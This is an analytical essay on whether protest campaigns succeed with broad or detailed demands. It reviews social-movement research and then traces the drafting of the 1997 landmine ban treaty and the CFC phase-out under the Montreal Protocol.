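In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the American sociologist William Gamson tried to measure which campaigners win by studying 53 American "challenging groups" active between 1800 and 1945. Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, explains that Gamson scored success in two ways. A group gained acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests. It gained new advantages if the people it claimed to represent got benefits during the challenge or just afterwards. Gamson called the outcome full response if a group gained both, pre-emption if it gained only new advantages, co-optation if it gained only acceptance, and collapse if it gained neither.

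Groups with a single issue did better than groups with several. Groups also did better when they were centralised and bureaucratic, when they avoided splits, and when they offered members benefits that outsiders could not share. Groups that used violence did better too, though other researchers have disputed this finding.

Gamson mostly compared two variables at a time, which can mislead. In a hypothetical set of 40 groups, 20 have one issue and 20 have several. Of the single-issue groups, 16 want something their opponents could tolerate and four want to get rid of their opponents. Of the multi-issue groups, four have tolerable aims and 16 want to get rid of their opponents. If three-quarters of the groups with tolerable aims succeed and only a quarter of the rest do, however many issues they have, then 13 of the single-issue groups succeed and seven of the multi-issue groups do, even though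 the number of issues has no effect.

Gamson published his data, so others could reanalyse it. Steedly and Foley (1979) used statistical methods that weigh several factors together, and found that success was related, in order of importance, to not seeking to displace opponents, the number of alliances, the absence of factions, specific and limited goals, and a willingness to use sanctions. Mirowsky and Ross (1981) concluded that what the protesters controlled, above all their beliefs, goals and organisation, mattered more than outside support or circumstances. Frey and colleagues (1992) analysed three versions of the sample and again found that groups did better at winning new advantages when they had no factions and did not seek to displace anyone.

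The result about displacement may matter more for campaigns against a technology than the one about single issues. Growers can still grow apples after a ban on K, but the ban may put a small manufacturer that makes nothing else out of business. Geuss's thought that companies like BP should not exist is clearly a displacement goal. If the pattern carries over to such campaigns, offering a substitute or a compensation fund could help a campaign win, because its opponent could then survive the demand. That would be a reason to have part of a plan, but Gamson's data cannot show that such offers have this effect.

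Jack Goldstone (1980) rejected most of Gamson's conclusions. After correcting what he saw as errors of method, he found that organisation and tactics affected neither whether groups succeeded nor when. He thought broad national crises mattered most. Giugni reports other critics' objections, including the small number of cases, the large share of trade unions among them, and the possibility that one group's success depended on another's. Goldstone's crises resemble Kingdon's windows in that both lie largely outside a campaign's control, even though the two researchers used quite different evidence. Data on 53 groups from before 1945 can't settle the dispute between Goldstone and Gamson.

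### A narrow demand is not a plan

More recent research appears to confirm that focus helps protests succeed. *Successful Protests Require Diversity and Focus* (Chupaska 2020) reports a study by Alessandro Piazza and Dan Wang, which found that protests against nuclear energy were most successful in winning concessions when they voiced a single common grievance. An earlier study by Wang, Hayagreeva Rao and Sarah Soule suggested a reason. When movements' interests become too broad, groups tend to splinter and take up causes far from their original one, which divides them further.

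A protest can have one clear grievance and no proposal. "This reactor is unsafe" leaves open whether the utility should close the plant, repair it or never start it up. In June 2020, Wang applied the finding to the protests over police brutality after the killing of George Floyd. He praised their single message and saw potential for reform, pointing to the Minneapolis City Council's efforts to dismantle its police department. The single message got the issue onto the ballot, but in November 2021 the city's voters rejected a measure to replace the department, after opponents had complained that it came without a concrete plan. The missing plan may not have decided the vote, because other things had changed by then, including the level of violent crime.

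Narrowness can also refer to the size of the change. Pellicer, Wegner and De Juan (2021), in *Preferences for the Scope of Protests*, define a protest as broad if it seeks a lot of change for a lot of people, such as toppling a government, and narrow if it seeks something smaller, such as paving a slum. In their survey experiment in two South African townships, respondents who were led to feel more able to bring about change tended to support broader protests, apparently because they blamed their problems on more systemic causes. The experiment did not test whether broad or narrow protests succeed, but it suggests that a campaign may lose followers if it shrinks its demand, at least among people who think they can win something bigger.

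Expert opinion gives some support to the idea that clear objectives help movements succeed. Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), run with the research group Social Change Lab, asked 120 academics what makes movements succeed. They named infighting and a "lack of clear political objectives" as the most important internal threats. Among tactical and strategic factors, they ranked the strategic use of nonviolent disruption first, above media coverage and ambitious goals. About 69% thought disruption effective for causes with high public awareness and support, but only 30% thought so for those with high awareness and low support.

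A clear objective can still be a broad demand, as "ban landmines" is. Some of the academics' comments also conflict with the advice to be modest. Colin Davis, of the University of Bristol, warned against softening demands in a possibly misguided attempt to win over political allies. Louisa Parks, of the University of Trento, described movements that present the authorities with something already done, such as declaring an area free of genetically modified crops or drafting their own rules on consultation and consent. Authorities then find it easier to recognise what exists. This is an argument for campaigners writing the text themselves, but it rests on one scholar's experience.

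People who cite this research in favour of detailed plans usually conflate different qualities of a demand. "Ban K in our town" covers one issue, has a clear objective and would be a fairly large change, but it doesn't specify how to implement the ban. A 60-page environmental charter covering K, street lighting and lorry traffic might specify inspectors and fines for all of them, but would be unfocused in Gamson's terms.

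| Research | What it recorded about the demand | What it compared this with | Did it record a drafted rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamson, in Giugni's account | One issue or several | Acceptance and new advantages | No |
| Steedly and Foley | Specific and limited goals; displacement of opponents | The same outcomes | No |
| Piazza and Wang, in Chupaska's account | One grievance or several | Concessions from the target | No |
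| Pellicer and colleagues | Amount of change and number of people affected | Public support for the protest | No |
| Apollo Surveys | Clear political objectives | Academics' opinion of what threatens success | No |

Steedly and Foley came closest to studying specified demands, but "specific and limited" combines two qualities that a demand can have separately. A demand to end all use of a technology by next March is specific but not limited. None of these researchers compared campaigns that had a detailed plan with similar campaigns that did not.

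### Credible solutions

Research on how movements present their case comes a little closer to measuring the role of a plan. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) reviews several such studies. Cress and Snow (2000) compared 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities and argued that, to affect policy, a group must both identify a problem and pose a credible solution. McCammon (2009) compared campaigns across American states for women's right to sit on juries. The campaigns that did well had presented the problem as serious and broad, given a clear rationale, and offered concrete evidence for the policy they proposed.

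A credible solution needs more detail than a slogan but much less than a blueprint. Opening juries to women was an unusually easy reform to describe, because juries already existed and the legislature could change who was eligible without creating a substitute or an inspectorate. By contrast, campaigners against a technology often make demands that are easy to state but hard to carry out.

A precise demand can also harm the movement that makes it. The Townsend Plan, an American movement of the 1930s, asked for a pension of $200 a month for older people and quickly gained almost a million members in 1934. It named a sum, a group of beneficiaries and a tax to pay for the pensions, so its demand was at least specified by the definitions used here. Yet the organisation could not present coherent testimony in Congress. Opponents also used the $200 figure, which had been chosen to attract members,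 to reduce public support for the bills the movement sponsored, which offered smaller amounts.

The Social Security Act of 1935 came out of a committee of officials and experts appointed by President Roosevelt. This fits Kingdon's distinction between the people who make a subject urgent and the people who write the policy alternatives. The Townsend movement's own plan failed, but its pressure still shifted spending in roughly the direction it wanted. Amenta and others found that legislators the movement had endorsed significantly increased spending on old-age programmes.

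Amenta and colleagues draw a wider lesson from such cases. A demand that recruits supporters may not persuade legislators or judges, so a movement must either change its language or leave that work to other organisations and sympathetic policymakers. Legal arguments based on rights, for example, work best in court, however well or badly they recruit supporters. Large movements can solve the problem by dividing the work among organisations. The orchard residents could protest while a sympathetic lawyer discusses definitions with the council.

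### Who gets the credit

All these findings depend on knowing whether a movement succeeded and whether it caused the success. Both are hard to establish, and the difficulty affects broad and specific demands differently.

*The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a book chapter with the same title as Giugni's paper, points out that goals may be as general as "saving the environment", and that groups within a movement may disagree about them. It's much harder to judge whether a campaign to protect nature succeeded than to check whether spraying stopped within 100 metres of the school. Studies may therefore leave out movements with vague goals or score them unreliably, which makes their success hard to compare with that of movements with specific demands.

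Gamson's standard also works best for movements with one main goal. Amenta and colleagues prefer to ask what benefits a movement brought to the wider group it claims to represent, so a campaign can fail to achieve its programme and still win substantial benefits. Campaigners who demand a total ban and get a strict limit on use would count as failures in one study and as influential in another.

It is also hard to establish whether a protest caused a concession. In 1995 the oil company Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea. Greenpeace called for a boycott, drivers avoided Shell's petrol stations, particularly in Germany, and Shell gave way within weeks. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, uses this as an apparently easy case and says that even here one cannot rule out in advance that a third party, such as a politician, changed the company's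 mind. The episode also shows that a specific demand can succeed without a plan. Greenpeace wanted one act stopped, and Shell had to find something else to do with the structure, which ended up in the foundations of a quay in Norway. Shell had the power and the money to carry out this alternative. A missing plan would matter more for a ban on a product that millions of people use.

People can also receive benefits that their organisations barely sought, so a benefit alone does not show that a campaign worked. John Skrentny found that Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians gained from affirmative action rules at the US Department of Labor although the organisations representing them had made little effort to get them. White ethnic groups sought inclusion but failed because of how policymakers perceived them.

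Studies of movements usually find that they influence the state. Amenta and colleagues collected every article on this influence published in five leading sociology journals from 2001 to 2009. The 45 articles covered 54 movements or organisations, and researchers found at least one positive relationship in 50 of these cases. Amenta and colleagues judged the influence strong in 18 cases, moderate in 20, weak in 12, absent in three and negative in one.

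These figures probably overstate movements' influence. More than half of the cases came from five of the largest American movement families, and large movements did better. Only three of 24 analyses of labour, black civil rights and feminism found weak influence or none, compared with 13 of 30 for the rest, counting the one negative result. Researchers also tend to choose cases where something happened, and journals may prefer studies that find an effect. In 47 of the 50 positive cases, influence depended on other circumstances, such as having political allies in office.

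Studies find that protest has most effect on agenda-setting, the earliest stage of making a law, and less on settling the contents, passing the bill and carrying it out. This may be because campaigners raise the subject and others write the text, or because researchers have looked mostly at protest and neglected slower methods such as lobbying, elections and lawsuits, a gap that Amenta and colleagues criticize. Movements also have particular trouble influencing military policy and issues where a lot of money or power is at stake. Giugni (2007) found that the antiwar movement had no influence on military spending. Campaigns over weapons face both obstacles, so they are a severe test of any demand, broad or detailed.

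Even a study that recorded blueprints would have to deal with reverse causation. If it found that campaigns with a full draft won twice as often as others, the drafts might have persuaded governments, but lawyers and officials may also be readier to help with a draft once a campaign looks likely to win. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing who wrote each draft, when they wrote it, and whether the government had already moved toward the campaign's position by then. Surveys of movements rarely record this, but treaty negotiations leave dated drafts, lists of sponsors and records of votes.

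## Writing the legal text: the landmine ban

The campaign against anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them, left a record of dated drafts and numbered amendments. Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights, formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. That October its steering committee called for an international ban on the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of the mines. This was a specified demand because it listed the acts to be banned, but it didn't define a mine, set a date for destroying stocks or explain how to check compliance.

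### A draft that came too early

A protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already restricted how armies could use landmines. At France's request, states met to review it in Vienna in autumn 1995 and in Geneva the following year. They worked by consensus, so a single government could block any change. *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (1998) describes the talks as dominated by attempts to write in loopholes for particular kinds of mine. The amended protocol of 3 May 1996 still allowed armies to use anti-personnel mines, although more than 40 states already supported a total ban.

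Werner Ehrlich, an Austrian diplomat at the review, became so frustrated that he drafted a ban treaty himself in April 1996. When he presented it to sympathetic governments and campaigners on 28 April, they thought a ban treaty so unlikely that they didn't discuss it. In July the Quaker UN Office in Geneva sent his draft to three governments and some campaign groups.

Canada then invited the governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa for a strategy conference in October 1996. Ehrlich arrived with an improved draft, but the European Union blocked its distribution. Even the campaign, which had called for a ban four years earlier, did not yet want to discuss the text. Both it and the International Committee of the Red Cross feared that negotiating a treaty so soon would waste time and distract governments from urgent practical measures.

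The conference chairman's plan of action nevertheless assigned Austria to write a first draft and Canada to produce a possible framework for verification. Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, closed the meeting by asking every government to come back and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Maslen and Herby (1998), two Red Cross staff members who attended the final negotiations, write in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that his appeal surprised the governments there. Only about 50 of them had publicly supported a ban.

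Ehrlich fits Kingdon's description of a policy entrepreneur. Austria could send a full text around the world in November because he had been working on it since April. The campaign had done much to create the opportunity, but the draft came from Ehrlich, a government official.

### The Austrian and campaign drafts

The campaign soon wrote its own treaty, dated January 1997, and circulated it to governments. The text filled four pages of a later conference report. Campaigners therefore produced a blueprint, or something close to one, but only after a government had done so.

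Both drafts drew on the 1992 Chemical Weapons Convention, whose full title refers to the prohibition of the "Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use" of those weapons. The campaign's title listed the same acts in the same order and added "Transfer". Similar wording in the final treaty is therefore weak evidence that the campaign wrote it. Better evidence comes from points where the campaign is known to have asked for something missing from Austria's November draft. The comparison below relies mainly on Maslen and Herby's history, the campaign's public statements, and two 1997 reports, Walkling's *111 States Consider Draft Treaty Banning Anti-Personnel Landmines* and Velin's *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*.

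| Subject | Austria's draft, November 1996 | The campaign's position | Treaty, September 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Mines "primarily" designed to be set off by a person | Delete "primarily" | Deleted, with an exemption for some anti-vehicle mines |
| Rebel groups | Ban applies in war and peace | Bind every party to a conflict expressly | No express rule; states must suppress violations on their territory |
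| Stockpiles | Destroy within one year, or two with a deferral | Rapid destruction | Destroy within four years |
| Mines in the ground | Clear within five years, or seven with an extension | Require destruction | Clear within ten years, with renewable extensions |
| Mines kept for training | Small amounts, on a register | Tight numerical limit | "Minimum number absolutely necessary" |
| Compliance | Annual reports and inspections on demand | Reports on stockpiles and minefields | Annual reports and fact-finding missions |
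| Survivors | Nothing | Social and economic reintegration | Help from states able to give it, including reintegration |

The last row shows the clearest case of campaign wording that survived. None of the three Austrian drafts included help for survivors, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's own history, *Adoption of the Convention*. The Red Cross asked for a duty to provide care and rehabilitation. The campaign then proposed adding social and economic reintegration, arguing that survivors need more than surgery and physical therapy, and the negotiators accepted the addition.

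Some campaigners also joined government delegations. Velin reports that at least four countries (Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands) included a member of a non-governmental organisation in theirs at the final conference, and that some of these people negotiated the article on assistance on their governments' behalf. This makes it harder to separate campaigners from drafters, at least for that article.

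The campaign and the Red Cross attended the conference as observers, so they needed a government to propose their wording. On at least one point the Red Cross suggested language after consulting the campaign, but *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* records that no government formally proposed it. The Red Cross also failed to get victim assistance included among the basic obligations in the treaty's first article. It had more success with the deadline for clearing mines. Some states thought ten years was unrealistic for heavily mined countries, while others feared that having no deadline would remove any urgency. The Red Cross proposed keeping the ten-year deadline but letting states apply for extensions, which is essentially what the treaty does.

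After the campaign's defeat on training mines, the treaty let governments keep a "minimum number" of them. During the negotiations, several governments said this meant a couple of thousand at most. Norway later announced that it would keep 50 and Austria 58, but Italy and Spain each announced 10,000. A specific limit in the treaty would have settled how many mines governments could keep.

### What counts as a landmine

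Scope was the most contested mechanism. The amended protocol defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. The Red Cross feared that a government could keep an obvious anti-personnel mine by claiming it had another primary purpose. A by-law in the orchard town would have the same weakness if it banned products "primarily designed" to kill insects, because the maker of K could market it as a leaf conditioner that also kills insects.

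Governments at the Vienna meeting in February 1997 split about evenly over whether to keep the November wording. Austria removed "primarily" from its March draft and, in exchange, exempted anti-vehicle mines fitted with anti-handling devices, which set off a mine when somebody tampers with it. When Germany and more than 20 other delegations adopted the amended protocol, they had said that "primarily" was meant to exempt such mines. Austria therefore kept the one exception they had openly defended and removed a word that could have exempted many other mines.

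The exemption left a smaller gap. An anti-handling device can be so sensitive that a passer-by sets off the mine by brushing against it, making it an anti-personnel mine in practice. At the final conference in Oslo, Britain proposed defining the device as one that reacts to tampering or an attempt to "otherwise intentionally disturb" the mine. Several states argued that this definition excluded devices triggered by an innocent touch, so the treaty would ban mines fitted with them. The chair of the working group on definitions reported an understanding of the definition to the full conference, and nobody objected. But an understanding is easier to dispute than a treaty clause, and the Red Cross said it would watch how governments applied the provision.

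The United States tried to use the same exemption much more broadly, to cover a system its forces had for scattering anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together from the air. American negotiators proposed that an anti-personnel mine lying "near" an anti-tank mine should count as an anti-handling device. According to Velin, one negotiator compared this to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow".

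The Americans also wanted an exception for Korea, a right to withdraw in wartime and a long deferral. The deferral in their final package was nine years, according to a Peace Magazine article by a campaigner who attended. The other delegations gave them an extra 24 hours, and the Canadian prime minister called President Clinton to suggest dropping every demand except the deferral. The United States withdrew from the talks on 17 September, and the remaining delegates agreed on the text in less than half an hour.

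The conference's rules helped supporters of the ban hold firm. Only states that had endorsed a declaration in Brussels that June, supporting a comprehensive ban, could vote. Ninety-seven had signed it at the time. Decisions needed two-thirds of the votes rather than consensus, and African states, many of them badly affected by mines, made up about a third of the participants. They opposed exceptions, so the American proposals had little chance of passing. The chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, never called a vote, although delegations had tabled at least 57 amendments. Opponents of the ban could watch the drafting but not block it. They could have blocked it at the United Nations' Conference on Disarmament, where the United States had wanted to hold the talks.

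### Checking without inspectors

Austria's November draft had stronger checks than the treaty. Any party could request an inspection of any place another party controlled. A Board of Eminent Experts would reject frivolous requests and order the remaining inspections within 24 hours.

Accounts differ on how governments received this. Walkling wrote that no delegate in Vienna supported any verification regime, because some feared foreign inspectors and others doubted that anyone could enforce it. Maslen and Herby recall a division between governments that wanted little or no verification and those that wanted procedures like the ones in disarmament treaties. The later record fits their account better. Germany wrote a paper on verification options and hosted a meeting on verification in Bonn in April, and the German and Mexican delegations were still arguing over the subject in Oslo.

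Opponents of inspections disliked the intrusion, but they also had practical reasons. Mines can be made without a large factory and are easy to smuggle and hide. Norway, Sweden and Switzerland thought detailed verification might discourage states from joining. Saint Lucia, speaking for the Organization of American States, said that Central American countries wanted to share information and receive help with clearance, and that this was better than trying to catch violators.

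The Red Cross wanted as much verification as possible but urged governments not to let the question delay the ban. It pointed out that states had largely respected earlier bans on particular weapons that had no verification provisions. The negotiations over nuclear testing, where inspections were a central issue, went very differently.

The compromise was Article 8, the longest in the treaty. A state that suspects another of a violation can request clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the suspected state has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the first state can take the matter to a meeting of all the parties, which can send a fact-finding mission by majority vote. The mission gives at least 72 hours' notice and may stay for up to 14 days. Afterwards the parties can ask the state to fix the problem, but the article provides no penalty if it refuses.

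Members of the treaty must also report each year on their stocks, minefields and destruction programmes. These reports depend on the honesty and competence of the governments that write them, and governments outside the treaty have no duty to report. In 1998 campaigners were already planning what Maslen and Herby called a "citizen-based monitoring mechanism". It became Landmine Monitor, whose annual report on the ban covers who has used, produced or transferred mines, how many people mines have killed or injured, and what governments have done about clearance and survivors.

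Landmine Monitor fills part of the gap because it does not depend on a government making an accusation, and it can cover rebel groups and states that never joined the treaty. Its researchers work for the campaign, which could tempt them to make the treaty look good, but they have published plenty of evidence that reflects badly on it, including evidence that Ukraine, a member, has used mines. However, they cannot demand entry to an army depot. Landmine Monitor's 2026 report found evidence of new mines along the border between Thailand and Cambodia, both members, but could not confirm who had laid them. A fact-finding mission might be able to establish that, if the treaty's members voted to send one.

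### Results

Many governments joined the treaty quickly. In December 1997, 14 months after Axworthy's appeal, 122 signed it. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, after 40 had ratified it.

Most states have joined the treaty, but many of the most heavily armed have not. By late 2025 it had 166 members and 31 states remained outside, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). All European Union members belonged at that time, as did all NATO members except the United States. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined.

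Five governments near Russia then left the Mine Ban Treaty, citing the threat to their security. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lebanon joined in May 2026, bringing the treaty to 162 members, including 22 of the EU's 27 countries and 26 of NATO's 32.

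The withdrawal clause helps explain the timing. A state can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. Some negotiators had wanted no right of withdrawal at all, because governments would be most tempted to use it in wartime, when the ban mattered most. The compromise gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave before one starts. Ukraine was already at war, so its withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war ended. In 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow.

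Most members appear to comply with the ban on use. Landmine Monitor's latest report found new use of anti-personnel mines by the governments of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Of these, only Ukraine belongs to the treaty. Non-state groups also laid mines in 12 countries. The treaty relies on governments to stop them, and those governments often don't control the territory concerned. The campaign had wanted an express clause on rebels, which would have made their duty clearer but probably wouldn't have stopped many of them.

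The effect on casualties is harder to judge. Mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024 and the most since 2020, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). In 1997 campaigners roughly estimated that mines alone claimed 26,000 victims a year. The two figures are hard to compare because the 2025 one counts recorded cases and includes other munitions. Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined the treaty, accounted for half of the 2025 total. Mines laid decades ago also keep killing after a government stops using them, and at least 65 countries and other areas still have confirmed or suspected contamination. Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), and the total area they cleared or released as safe was lower than the year before.

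### What the simple ban gained and lost

Supporters of the treaty credit its success to a simple rule. States undertake "never under any circumstances" to use the mines, and the negotiators refused every exception for a particular country or type of war. An exception for Korea would have invited other governments to ask for exemptions for their own borders. In a speech published by Human Rights Watch, one of the campaign's negotiators recalled going to Oslo afraid that a long series of small amendments would ruin the draft, but thought it came out stronger.

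To attract the United States, Canada had considered a looser design, a general convention with separate protocols on production, stockpiling, transfer and use. Each state could have chosen which protocols to accept. The United States rejected the idea and preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, which could not even agree to put a ban on its 1997 agenda.

Besides simplicity, Maslen and Herby credit Selebi's chairmanship and the media attention that followed the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, shortly before the conference. Eighty-nine states adopted the text in September, and the campaign's negotiator attributes the jump to 122 signatures largely to the Nobel Peace Prize that the campaign won in October. The central rule was simple, but the treaty has 22 articles, and its drafters spent much of their effort on deadlines, definitions and reporting duties. The campaign for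 a treaty banning nuclear weapons later copied this model.

Critics reply that the refusal to compromise kept out the countries whose mines mattered most. Australia wanted a treaty that could attract every state, and warned that this one might become a "permanent partial solution". A senior source told Velin that the details on definition and verification had alienated Russia, China and India.

Milder wording probably would not have brought them in. Delegates in Oslo told Velin that China and Russia would not sign any unambiguous ban in the foreseeable future, however far the text went to satisfy the Americans. The amended protocol of 1996 had been an attempt to write rules that all of these countries could accept, and it left them free to use mines. The United States might have joined if it had been given the exceptions it wanted, and its membership could have put some pressure on others.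 But it would have kept its mines in Korea, so participation would have grown more than compliance.

The withdrawals give the critics a better argument. Poland and Finland, which have now left the treaty, were among the states that asked in 1997 for more time to destroy their stocks. The American and Russian governments said then that they needed to develop alternatives to mines before they could sign, and in 1998 the United States gave 2006 as its target date. The treaty provides for help with clearing minefields, destroying stocks and caring for survivors, but it contains nothing on what an army should use instead of mines to defend a border.

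## Setting the timetable and finding substitutes: the CFC phase-out

The landmine ban left each army to decide what to use instead. Governments couldn't leave CFC users to do the same, because in the 1980s people relied on CFCs to keep food cold, blow insulating foam and clean circuit boards. In 1987, when nobody had substitutes for all of these uses, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve consumption over about a decade. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

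### From spray cans to a worldwide phase-out

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina concluded that CFCs rise unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs much of the radiation that causes skin cancer. That year the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban CFCs in spray cans. The demand was specific and limited to one use, and it needed no plan for substitutes because shops already sold them. Millions of people switched to pump sprays and roll-ons, according to NRDC's *We Saved the Ozone Layer. We Can Save the Climate* (2012), and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned nearly all CFC aerosols in 1978.

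Other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s production was back at its 1974 peak. The EPA had declared in 1980 that the remaining emissions threatened human health, but it took no action after Ronald Reagan became president. In November 1984 two NRDC lawyers, David Doniger and Alan Miller, sued the agency. They argued that the Clean Air Act required it to regulate any substance it judged likely to endanger health by damaging the ozone layer, and that it had already made that judgement about CFCs.

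The EPA chose to settle. An order that a federal judge approved in May 1986 required the agency to propose either rules or no action by May 1987 and to decide finally by November, a deadline the court later moved to August 1988. NRDC had won a timetable for studying the problem, but no commitment to regulate. Two State Department lawyers, Colson and Kennedy (1987), nevertheless advised in *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions* that a decision to do nothing would not survive in court, because the EPA had already put on record that the risk was large. Opponents of a treaty now had to compare it with American rules that would bind only American companies.

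In 1986 Doniger proposed a worldwide phase-out, in ten years, of the main CFCs, some other chlorinated compounds, and halons (bromine compounds used in some fire extinguishers). He thought health grounds alone would justify an immediate ban, but accepted that companies needed time to develop and sell alternatives. In NRDC's *Happy Birthday to the Ozone Layer*, he later recalled the first step as a cut of 85% within five years. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986), which records a meeting where he presented the plan, gives 80%.

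This was still a specified demand, though an unusually detailed one, with a scope, a timetable and an argument about how substitutes would appear. It did not explain how to count a country's CFCs, how to share the cuts among countries, or what to do about governments that refused to join.

### Who brought what to Leesburg

In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty on the ozone layer, but could not agree on limits to CFCs. The United States and its allies wanted every country to ban CFC sprays, as they had mostly done. The European Community wanted every country to cap production capacity, as it had done, though its own cap was higher than what its factories were making. UNEP then organised workshops where experts could compare the options before formal talks resumed. Participants at the September 1986 workshop in Leesburg, Virginia, discussed about 30 papers from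 a wide range of organisations.

| Who brought it | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| NRDC | The ten-year phase-out, with advice to companies to start on substitutes early |
| World Resources Institute, a think tank | A model of chlorine in the stratosphere under different caps and bans |
| EPA | How deep the cuts would have to be; effects on costs, trade and poorer countries |
| RAND Corporation, a research institute | Whether to regulate at once or wait five to ten years |
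| ICF, a consultancy | A list of the choices that make up any control strategy |
| Canada | A global limit, shared out by population and national income, with regular reviews |
| Sweden | A way to measure each country's use |
| European Community | A defence of its capacity cap |
| Japan | A provisional cap, with a conference after about five years to reconsider it |
| Atochem, a French CFC maker | A world production ceiling, adjusted to measurements of the atmosphere |
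| British rubber manufacturers | The cost of capturing CFCs in foam factories |

Some of these papers undermined the positions that governments had brought to the earlier talks. Irving Mintzer of the World Resources Institute estimated that, without controls, chlorine in the stratosphere would reach 14 parts per billion by 2075. Bans on particular uses, such as sprays or foam, would still leave 12 to 14, because producers would sell the same chemicals for other uses. Capping production at existing capacity would leave 11, but capping it at actual 1984 production would leave only 7. A ban on using K on apples would be similarly weak if the manufacturer could sell it to pear growers instead.

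John Hoffman of the EPA explained why delay would be harmful. If a factory released 100 kilograms of CFC-11 in 1987, 84 would still be in the air in 2000 and 56 in 2030. The world would have to cut emissions by 85% just to stop concentrations from rising. Governments therefore had good reason to know, a year before they agreed to halve consumption, that halving it would not be enough.

James Hammitt of RAND turned the argument about the burden of proof into a cost comparison. He assumed that acting now and acting later would protect the ozone layer equally well. Suppose, with invented figures, that modest cuts now would cost $3 billion. Waiting would cost nothing if cuts prove unnecessary, but $10 billion if they prove necessary, because companies would then have to make deeper cuts in a hurry. Acting now has the lower expected cost if the chance that cuts will be necessary is above 30%.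 Under a broad range of assumptions, Hammitt put the threshold between 30% and 50%. His method required a rough estimate of what the cuts would cost, but not a finished list of substitutes.

### Production, imports and exports

Formal negotiations began that December. In a footnote to UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), the lawyers who prepared it in July stated that they had written the structure of the article on controls, and that UNEP's executive director had added all its figures after informal talks in Brussels. The article's basic design, a freeze followed by scheduled cuts, came from an American proposal. Doniger attended the negotiations as an observer.

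Negotiators still disagreed about what to limit. The Europeans wanted to control only production. In an oral history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), Robert Reinstein, an American trade official who joined the talks in April 1987, explains why others objected. Europe exported about 40% of its output, so its producers could meet a production limit by exporting less, with little effect on their customers at home.

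The alternative was to limit consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports none and exports 40 consumes 60 tonnes. The table shows what that country could do if the treaty required a 50% cut.

| Rule | Production | Exports | Consumption at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the treaty | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Halve production only | 50 | 0 | 50 |
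| Halve consumption only | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Halve both | 50 | 20 | 30 |

Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of CFCs, uses 60 and exports 40, and a treaty requires a cut of half. If the limit covers only production, the country could keep all 50 tonnes it still makes, so its own users would lose a sixth of their supply and its foreign customers would lose everything. If the limit covers only consumption, the factories can keep running and sell the surplus to countries outside the treaty. With limits on both, a country that produces its full allowance must export at least 20 tonnes, so users at home and abroad can each get half of what they had.

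Reinstein recalls working out this compromise with a friend from the European Commission over dinner and too much beer. Both men had instructions to hold to their opposing positions, so they asked Ingrid Kökeritz, a Swedish official, to propose it. When she did, each called it interesting and promised to take it home. During the final conference, Reinstein had to get it past the EPA, which wanted a harder line.

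Kökeritz may deserve more credit than she gets in this story. In her paper at Leesburg, seven months before Reinstein joined the talks, she had already set out the formula of production plus imports minus exports, and someone in the discussion suggested calling the result "consumption". She had wanted to count CFCs inside products too, but the July draft counted only the bulk chemicals, which customs officers could track more easily than the gas in every imported refrigerator.

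The negotiators also weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys. CFC-12 counts as 1 and CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, as 0.8. A country using 60 tonnes of CFC-12 and 50 of CFC-113 therefore starts at 60 + 40 = 100 units, and can reach 80 by giving up 20 tonnes of CFC-12, 25 of CFC-113, or a mixture. Governments could begin with the uses with the cheapest alternatives and leave the hard ones until later, so nobody needed to know in 1987 how to replace more uses than the next deadline required.

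### Countries outside the treaty

A restriction on CFCs would fail if factories moved to countries that had not joined, so Reinstein and his colleagues planned trade rules in three stages. Members would stop trading the chemicals themselves with non-members, then restrict imports of products containing them, such as refrigerators, and finally study whether to restrict products made with them, such as computer chips. Reinstein was thinking partly of South Korea, whose manufacturers could have undercut American refrigerators by using the cheaper old chemicals. As international trade law required, a non-member could escape the restrictions by showing that it followed the same limits.

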